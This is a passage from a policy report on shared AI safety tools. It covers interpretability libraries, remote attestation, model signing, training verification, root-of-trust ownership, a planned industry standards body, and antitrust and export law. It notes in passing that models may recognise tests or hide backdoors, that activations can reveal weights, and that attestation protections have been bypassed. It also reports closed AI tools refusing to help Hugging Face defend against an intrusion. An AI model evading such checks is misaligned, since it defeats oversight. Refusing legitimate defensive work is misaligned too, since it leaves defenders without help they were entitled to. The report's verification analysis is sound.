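Researchers have also tended to study open models weaker than the best available. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey, 60.6% of interpretability papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. This matters because some behaviour appears only in larger models. *vLLM-Lens* cites work that found signs of test awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, but not in smaller models. UK AISI's library can run lie-detection tests on Kimi K2.5 in under five minutes on 16 chips. The three largest models in that trial were all Chinese. British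 researchers can therefore study the internals of leading Chinese models without an agreement with China, while most outsiders can't study Claude's.

Common formats could help outside researchers study closed models. NNsight can store an experiment as a file, separate from the model. In principle, a researcher could send that file to a developer, which would run the experiment on its own computers and return the result. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could support this while keeping their weights secret.

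The developer would have to restrict what it returned, because activations can reveal weights. Many layers multiply a list of *d* numbers by a table of weights, *W*. If an outsider could record what goes in and comes out for *d* independent examples, and arranged them as the columns of *X* and *Y*, then

*Y* = *W*·*X*, so *W* = *Y*·*X*⁻¹

In Llama 3.1 8B, *d* is 4,096 for many layers, and a few pages of text could in principle provide enough examples. A developer might therefore return only a summary, such as how often a lie detector was right. The outsider would then need some assurance that the developer had run the experiment on the right model.

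A common format would help more with comparing methods than with comparing features. Two developers could report how well the same kind of lie detector worked at the same point in their models. But feature 50,705 in one sparse autoencoder has no particular connection to feature 50,705 in another, because each training run produces its own list of features.

There is also no single accepted format. TransformerLens 3.0 has introduced uniform names for the points where researchers can read activations. Lin's *Introducing* (2026) announced a separate library, interp-engine, with its own 34 standard points. NDIF has also started an interchange format, but NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* showed that the format had attracted almost no outside interest by April 2026. The maintainers could agree on a common standard and keep their separate libraries.

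### Would joint ownership help?

Joint ownership would add little to the libraries that open licences and steady funding couldn't provide. At the rate Meyer requested, five full-time maintainers would cost

5 × $5,000 × 12 = $300,000 a year

Experienced engineers usually cost more, but even at three times that rate the total would be under $1 million. A few developers or foundations could pay this without agreeing on who votes on the code.

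Having separate libraries also lets researchers find mistakes by comparing results. Lin compared interp-engine's results with those of other libraries on more than 50 models and found several errors in the others. If everyone moved to one jointly owned library, researchers would have nothing to compare it with and might mistake a wrong number for a discovery about the model.

| Part | Gain from common use | Supplied anyway? | Harm from disclosure | Can all parties check it? | Cost if it fails everywhere | Verdict |
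|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library code | Moderate | Yes, but upkeep is thin | Low | Yes | Moderate, because errors can look like findings | Open licence, separate owners, steady funding |
| Names and experiment formats | High | Partly | Low | Yes | Low | Common standard |
| Components for open models | High | Partly, and not for every model | Low to moderate | Yes, with enough computing power | Low | Open licence, with shared funding for important models |
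| Components and activations for closed models | Moderate | Yes, by developers | High | Only by those admitted | Moderate | Private, with outside researchers admitted |
| Computing service | High | Too little | Low for open models | Partly | Moderate, because research would stop | Public funding; joint ownership by friendly governments if they need a larger one |

Joint ownership suits the computing service better than the code because users of the service compete for a limited supply. Governments that paid for a larger cluster together would need rules on how to divide its time and which models to load. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says the agency wants to turn the national programme that supplies some of NDIF's computing into a lasting public asset, but it serves American researchers. Allied governments could build an international version. The United States and China would have more trouble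 sharing one, since a partner could use the same chips to train models.

Shared control might also become useful if developers began running outside researchers' experiments on closed models. This would require rules on which activations a researcher may record and what the developer must return. A developer that wrote those rules alone could exclude the experiments most likely to embarrass it, so outside researchers would need a say in the rules even if the developer kept full control of its model.

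## Attestation tooling

When a developer runs an outsider's experiment on a closed model and sends back the result, the outsider can't tell which model produced it. Attestation tooling can provide evidence of which model was used. The signed statement it produces is useful only if other people believe it, whereas a classifier still protects a company even if its rivals think the classifier is worthless.

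### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check what software a distant machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or change. The exchange has five steps:

1. The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reply with an old statement.
2. The hardware measures each piece of software as it loads, by computing its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, and adds it to a running measurement.
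3. A secret key inside the chip signs the final measurement together with the random number.
4. The outsider checks the signature, using a certificate that the chip's maker issued for that chip.
5. The outsider compares the measurement with a published reference value for the software it expects.

The hardware updates the running measurement by the rule

new measurement = *H*(old measurement, *H*(software))

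where *H* is the hash function. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value.

If every check passes, the outsider has evidence that genuine hardware started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of reference values, and trust in the chip maker.

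### Proving that the served model is the tested one

Suppose a developer wants to show customers that the model answering them is the one an evaluator tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to do this that keeps the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer:

1. A protected machine starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The developer and the evaluator each check its attestation, then use the key to send it the weights and the test.
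2. The machine computes a fingerprint of each. Say the weights give 7c1e… and the test gives 93ab….
3. The machine runs the test, signs a statement that model 7c1e… scored 92% on test 93ab…, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. To serve customers, the developer loads its weights into another protected machine, which computes their fingerprint again and stops if it isn't 7c1e….
5. Each customer gets a signed statement with every answer, linking it to the question, the model's fingerprint and the score, and can check it against the log.

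If the developer substitutes a cheaper model or retrains this one, the fingerprint no longer matches. Ordinary updates are also awkward, because each new version needs a new test. Schnabl and colleagues allow for compressed models by having a protected machine compress the model and sign a statement linking the two fingerprints. The statement shows where the compressed model came from, but the two versions may still behave differently.

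Their prototype ran a small Llama model on CPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the protection and $2.61 without it, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. They expect a version that runs on GPUs with built-in protection to cost much less.

A valid statement doesn't prove that the model is safe. The test may have been too easy, or the model may have recognised it as a test. The weights may contain a backdoor, which a matching fingerprint wouldn't reveal. The instructions and tools around the model can also change its behaviour, and the statement doesn't cover them unless the machine measures them too.

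The statement also doesn't prove that no other copy is running elsewhere. The developer could give its own staff an untested version without safeguards. Locking weights to approved hardware would help. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on such a standard from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. A lock also can't recall copies made before it was in place.

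### Signed models and signed pictures

Model signing is more limited but already works. It shows who published a model and that nobody has altered the files since, but nothing about the machine that runs them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or builds on it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a format that lists a hash for each file and puts one signature on the whole list, so nobody can swap a single file unnoticed.

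Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that lets them log in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public log. The publisher then has no long-lived key that someone could steal, but users have to trust Sigstore and the account provider.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model published in its catalogue since March 2025. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle uses the same signing format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Google and NVIDIA compete in AI chips, but both helped write the specification, and each keeps its own keys.

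C2PA content credentials do a similar job for pictures and recordings. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition behind the standard in 2021. A camera or image generator writes a record of how it made the file, adds a hash of the picture, and signs both. A viewer can tell if someone has changed the picture since. But anyone can strip the record out, and many websites do so automatically, so viewers can't conclude anything from a missing record.

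A signed record can also be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the camera could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

### What AI chips can attest in 2026

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a protected machine processes it, and uses attestation to show that the protection is on. Large AI models have been hard to protect this way because they run on many chips at once. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the main limitation as the lack of support for several graphics chips working together. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects a full rack of 72 graphics chips and 36 processors, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do so. One rack should be enough to serve a very large model, but frontier training runs use hundreds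 or thousands of chips.

The person checking a rack has to know that every chip is genuine and that the chips and switches form one protected system. An NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, listed this as a challenge.

Companies are selling this technology mainly as privacy for customers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. OpenAI began testing a similar service with a few customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Customers could also use the same equipment to find out which model answered them.

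Estimates of when that will be routine vary. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, puts attested inference two to three years away and blames the delay more on companies' product decisions than on missing technology. But he thinks certificates for individual answers, like the one in the example above, need another five to ten years of research. He also found that none of the large providers offering evaluation services signed the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that proof that a developer had trained, evaluated and deployed the same model would be possible within one to four years, but expressed doubt that existing chips were secure enough.

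Those doubts are reasonable. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop attackers with physical access to the machine, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that protected environments aren't designed to stop such attackers. A data centre's operator always has physical access. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could divert some attested connections from a genuine machine to a compromised one.

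Other failures came from the software and settings around the chip. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breached server whose operator had left it in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Professional audits of this software are rare. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed the same flaw in code they had all examined.

### Verifying training data and compute

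Checking how a developer trained a model is much less mature. In the method of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the developer gives a verifier its data, its code, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier then makes three checks:

- **Starting point and order.** A hash of the dataset determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the dataset changes both, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same model.
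- **Memorisation.** A model remembers data best just after training on it. For a piece of data *d* and saved weights *W*, the verifier computes *M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen data − loss on *d*, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If *M* doesn't jump where the developer says it used *d*, the claim is suspect.
- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats a few short segments of the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

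The first two checks add about 1.3% to the cost of training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. The memorisation check can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Retraining can find it, but would miss a modest amount hidden in a few segments. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and it reveals the developer's secrets to the verifier.

A verified record of training also gives an estimate of the compute used:

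*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Choi and colleagues' main experiment used a model with 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens, so *C* was about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, which is about 1.5 million times as much.

Newer methods work on somewhat larger models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights at every training step in a signed chain, then replays randomly chosen steps. For a model with two billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. However, the practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which is hard to justify when the trainer is a state.

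*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so it needs no trusted chip. The developer first commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the paper covered took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof verifies the model's score but doesn't show what data the model was trained on, and proving the entire training process still takes far too much computation.

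### Who holds the root key

Attestation has the strongest case for common control, because it only works if other parties trust it. It also faces the hardest obstacle, which is that verifying a chip's attestation ultimately depends on a key belonging to the chip's maker. Anyone who controls that key could certify a fake chip and have it sign anything. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese verifier would have to trust that they haven't given the US government their keys, which no inspection of a chip could confirm. An American verifier would have the same problem with a chip from Huawei.

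In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied there were any, but a manufacturer can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden functions.

Companies face a version of this problem too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Google designs many of the chips that run its models, so a rival would want someone other than Google to certify those chips.

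Attestation is harder for rivals to trust than AES, which is public mathematics with no master key, because attestation has to start from a physical object that somebody made. Any weakness in the signatures it uses also affects it, including any that the December 2026 cryptography warning turns out to cover, and keys inside chips are hard to replace.

### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

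Web browsers already rely on roots of trust in many countries. Each browser has a list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys. In 2011 almost any authority could issue a certificate for any site, so a browser was only as safe as the least secure authority on its list.

That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Investigators found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false Google certificate, which let someone read Gmail users' messages. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July but hadn't told the public. The news came out in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had its own record of Google's genuine keys. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went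 bankrupt in September.

Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013. Authorities submit certificates to logs that anyone can search, and each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack receipts from more than one log. The logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that a certificate is in a log of *n* certificates takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 30 for a billion certificates. Outsiders can also check that a log hasn't deleted or rewritten anything.

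A log lets a site's owner find out about a false certificate, though it can't stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's sites without permission. After further failures by Symantec, browsers stopped trusting its certificates.

Chip makers could record every chip certificate in a public log, as certificate authorities do for websites. A website owner like Google can spot a false entry in those logs because it knows which certificates it requested. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows which chips are real, so outsiders couldn't tell a false chip certificate from a genuine one. If buyers registered the chips they receive, an auditor could look for certificates with no matching delivery.

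### Open designs, several roots and joint development

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly developed Caliptra, an open design for the root of trust inside data-centre chips. Anyone can inspect the design for backdoors, but a buyer still has to trust the factory to build it as published. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concludes that no single check makes a chip trustworthy against a highly capable adversary.

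A second approach is to use several roots. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different makers' hardware. Suppose three makers' systems each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If the verifier insists that all three agree, a false result requires all three to fail:

0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

But each system also holds the weights and test questions, so a leak requires only one to fail:

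1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Using several roots therefore makes the result more believable but the secrets less safe. An American developer is unlikely to load its best model onto a Chinese chip. The method suits open-weight models better, since their weights are already public. It works only if the verifier requires the roots to agree. If the verifier accepts any one of the three, a single compromised root could deceive it, just as a single compromised certificate authority could deceive a browser before Certificate Transparency.

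Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid trusting any shared processor. In their design, a device at the edge of a data centre hashes everything that enters or leaves. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator can watch that connection through a passive splitter in the optical fibre to confirm that nothing else gets out. When the device needs random numbers, the operator and verifier generate them together so that neither can choose the result. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

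If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would be about 0.3%. So the method is much better at catching a large secret workload than a single forbidden message.

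Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Inspectors would still have to make sure no other cable left the building, and the device can't detect an undeclared data centre. Bucknall and colleagues mention spot checks of chip shipments as one safeguard for compute verification.

They rate verification as one of the less risky areas for cooperation and say rivals may be more willing to trust tools they developed together. They cite a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. Each side brought its own instruments, so neither had to rely on the other's readings. States could similarly agree on one open design for AI verification equipment and each build their own. A partner could still hide a flaw in the common design, so each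 side would need engineers able to find it.

### Which parts to share

| Part | Gain from common use | Supplied anyway? | Harm from disclosure | Can all parties check it? | Cost if it fails everywhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement formats and checking software | High | Mostly | Low | Yes | High, because false statements would pass | Common standard, with several open programs |
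| Model and media signing | High | Yes | Low | Yes | Moderate | Common standard, with separate keys |
| Reference values and public logs | High | Partly | Low | Yes | High, unless several parties keep logs | Joint ownership |
| Design of the root of trust | High | Partly | Low | Yes for the design, only partly for the chips | High, because chips are hard to repair | Joint ownership, published |
| Root keys | Low | Yes, by chip makers | Very high | No | High | Private, with several makers |
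| Devices for checking a treaty | High | Too little | Low | Yes, if each side builds its own | High | Joint ownership by the states concerned |
| Training records | Moderate | Partly | High | Only by those admitted | High, if they leak | Private, with published methods |

The list of reference values needs joint owners because whoever edits it decides which software counts as approved. A developer that could change the list alone could approve its own altered version of the software. Several parties should keep separate copies of the log, and each verifier should be free to stop accepting a stolen key without waiting for a vote.

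American developers could set up such a log now, since most of them already buy NVIDIA's chips and accept its key. An arrangement between the United States and China can't rely on that key, so it would have to use equipment that each side builds for itself, and mathematical proofs as they become efficient enough for large models.

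## Possible owners and the law on cooperation between competitors

Secret test questions, incident identifiers and lists of approved software would each need a body to hold them on behalf of several competing companies. Companies could use a software foundation, a looser alliance or a developers' forum, and governments could use their testing institutes or the United Nations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

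| Body | Who votes | Who pays | Who is shut out | Who can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Mainly eight large companies | Member companies | Nobody from the code, but most members from the board | Any member, with a copy of the code |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Each tool's own steward | Each contributor, for its own tool | Nobody from the open tools | Any partner, with its own tool |
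| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Member developers | Non-members, from shared warnings | Any member, with what it has learned |
| Network of government institutes | Governments, by agreement | Each government | Countries outside the network, such as China | Any government |
| A UN body | Member states | Member states | Companies, from the vote | Any state, by ceasing to cooperate |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Probably developers | Undecided, but the first evaluations would leave out Meta and many open-model developers | Probably any developer, since no law requires membership |

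### Foundations, alliances and forums

The Agentic AI Foundation is the closest thing to a common home for code. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 with three projects, and it had ten by October 2026, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and China's Alibaba contributed four of them that month. Alibaba's project manages the sealed environments in which developers train and test agents. Contributing a project doesn't give Alibaba one of the eight board seats that companies such as Google and Microsoft hold.

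A donor can still benefit from a tool it has given away. OpenAI donated a common format for connecting software to AI models, which it based on the format it already used. Programs written for OpenAI's models therefore fit the common format with little change, while competitors have to adapt.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and its partners formed in July 2026, doesn't own tools. Microsoft contributes a program that finds software bugs, and SpaceXAI contributes a coding agent, but each company keeps control of its own tool. Hugging Face has offered its safe file format for model weights to another body, the PyTorch Foundation. The alliance's announcement sets no fees or voting rules, and part of its purpose is to persuade governments not to restrict open models.

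NVIDIA supports that case by citing a break-in at Hugging Face. Closed AI tools couldn't distinguish the company's defenders from attackers and refused to help, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The incident is a good reason for defenders to have tools they can run themselves. For that they need an open licence, but not a vote on how the tools are governed.

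The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the developers' private exchange of warnings, is also writing a framework for jailbreaks. It is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and will review them "in consultation with our members". Letting outsiders advise while members decide suits a list of threats that the members themselves use, but it would be a poor way to control a test that the public relies on to judge those members.

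### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on it.

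FINRA writes rules for brokerages, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members' fees pay for much of this work. But the law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's board also has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

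Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted the government to have a role. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order didn't win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources who spoke to The Information.

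The planned Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

As of September, the working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to do it all. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, though the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. The companies hoped to launch the Authority between the end of 2026 and early 2027, so it could open within weeks.

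Critics object first that the companies would be policing themselves. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Stan notes that nobody has yet explained how the Authority would enforce its rules. The companies can answer that they asked for federal oversight and didn't get it, and that few others could pay for enough computing power and expert staff. This is a fair defence of industry funding, which FINRA also relies on. But the SEC can overrule FINRA, and the defence doesn't explain who could overrule the Authority if it were too lenient with its founders. Giving outsiders a majority on the board and publishing each auditor's findings would help, but a developer could still leave the Authority after a bad result.

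The second complaint is about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models probably wouldn't face the first evaluations, though they could once their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first would spare them some expense. But the Authority would also set the capability threshold, and these developers would later be bound by it without having had a part in the decision.

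Open-model developers have a practical reason to want a vote. If the Authority required every developer to monitor its users for signs of weapons research, OpenAI could comply because its models run on computers it controls, but a developer whose customers download the weights could not, however carefully it tested its models. A rule about results, such as a limit on how much harmful help a model gives after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, would at least apply to both. An open model might still fail, but it would fail because it was dangerous rather than because of its developer's business model.

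A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work raised the broader concern that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to respond to public worry without solving the problem. The Authority's first year should provide evidence on this. The criticism will seem right if the Authority never delays a release or publishes an unwelcome result in that time.

### Setting standards and owning tools

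Most of the Authority's planned work involves writing standards, which it can do without owning a tool. A standard might require a developer to test a model's hacking ability, report how much computing power the tester used, and show the logs to a qualified auditor. The developer could meet this standard with Inspect or any other harness.

If the Authority ran the tests itself, it would need computing power, software and secret questions. The companies that controlled the Authority would then control the questions used to test their own models. The Authority could avoid this by requiring its members to use a test owned by somebody else, such as a group of government institutes. This would also save money, since CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have already built much of what the Authority would need.

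### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend an agreement by showing that it did some good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

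| What rival developers do together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Build a common test, or attack one another's models to find flaws | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Exchange incident reports and test methods | Rule of reason, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Agree to pause development when a model fails a test | Serious risk of being illegal *per se* |
| Agree on prices, or divide up customers | Illegal *per se* |
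| Pause because a law requires it | No violation |

A shared test is legally safer than an agreement on release dates, which takes a choice away from customers. With a shared test, each company can still compete on what it does with the result, and the test may increase competition by letting customers compare products.

The American car industry shows how joint research can turn into collusion. In the 1950s the carmakers began to pool their research on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay installing the equipment, partly by agreeing that none would install it before a common date. They settled that year. European regulators made a similar distinction in 2021, when they fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The carmakers were allowed to develop exhaust-cleaning technology together, but they had also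 agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required.

A shared safety test could violate antitrust law in the same way if its results automatically bound every developer. Felstead discusses a scheme in which several developers use one auditor and all pause certain work if any model fails. The auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still delay another company's product. Joint owners of a test can lower this risk by letting each developer decide alone how to respond to its score.

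On September 18, 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying subscribers over an alleged slowdown in AI development, arguing that it would make their subscriptions less valuable. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the customers don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption. The customers will have to show that the executives made an agreement, since a company that slows down on its own doesn't break Section 1. The complaint, as reported, doesn't concern a shared testing tool.

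A standards body can also break the law by keeping competitors out. In 1980, makers of steel electrical pipe recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe in its building code. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court later refused to shield one of the steel companies from an antitrust verdict. If a few developers wrote a standard that open models couldn't meet, and customers then refused to buy anything without the Authority's approval, Cohere or Meta could bring a similar case. Evidence that those companies had a real chance to object to the standard would help the Authority's defence.

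### The cooperative research statute and proposals for change

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, experiments, testing of models and exchanges of research information, so Felstead thinks that developers who designed common tests together would probably qualify. Courts would then have to judge their project under the rule of reason. If the developers also notified the government of the project and later lost an antitrust lawsuit over it, they would owe the victims' actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

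The protection applies only to companies that make or carry out a contract, so an informal understanding may not qualify. It excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it would not cover a joint pause. Standards bodies get similar protection, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. A body run by three developers for themselves might not meet those conditions, and even if it did, the statute would protect the body but not the companies taking part.

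Competitors that want to cooperate now have less official guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject, which included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered research projects that had at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that the zones would have helped frontier developers anyway, because there are so few of these companies.

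Felstead's 2025 paper and a shorter article, Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, set out several remedies:

- Congress could amend the cooperative research statute to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.
- It could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do this, while letting the government ask a court to stop abuses.
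- The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research.
- Developers could describe a specific project to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

These proposals met hostility once the companies began asking for something similar. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so Felstead hoped he might favour new ones. But in September Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for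 a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

This dispute is mostly about developers agreeing to slow down, which matters much less for jointly owned tools. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead agrees that most such work would probably survive a lawsuit, but worries that the fear of being sued is enough to stop it. Some evidence supports this worry, since doubts about antitrust law have limited what developers tell one another about distillation. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that lawyers were still debating in November whether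 a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Developers that want a common test could go ahead by keeping the project separate from any talk of pausing and asking the Justice Department to review it first.

### Export controls and published software

American export controls restrict open tools less than private ones. The main rules don't cover most software that its owner has published for anyone to download, although some unusual encryption software requires notice to the government first. A Chinese institute can therefore use a published American test harness without a licence.

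Sharing unpublished software is harder. American companies need a licence to send many goods, programs or technical details to foreign organisations on the US government's Entity List. Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025. Its engineers can download a published tool like anyone else. But if Zhipu co-owned that tool with an American developer, the developer would probably need a licence to send Zhipu an unreleased version or explain privately how part of the tool worked.

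These rules have disrupted standards work. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, some American companies stopped discussing technical details at meetings that Huawei attended. In 2020 the Commerce Department made an exception for standards work with Huawei, and in 2022 it extended the exception to other listed organisations. The exception covers rivals writing a common format together, but not building and owning a product.

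Model weights could face separate export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, with an exemption for published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Any similar rule would be a problem for a weapons classifier, because its owners would have good reason to keep the weights private and so could not use the exemption.

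### What governments have agreed to

Government institutes have the strongest claim to own tests that developers shouldn't control. The founding members of their international network include the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The network has run joint tests but doesn't own a common set of questions, and each institute depends on its own government for money and legal powers.

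In the United States those powers are weak. In August the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced models can hack into computers, but developers may decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In June OpenAI proposed that Congress strengthen CAISI and override state AI laws (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The White House has set a deadline of December 31 for hiring outside auditors. The Standards Authority may not exist by then, so the first auditors will probably start work before it has decided what qualifications auditors need.

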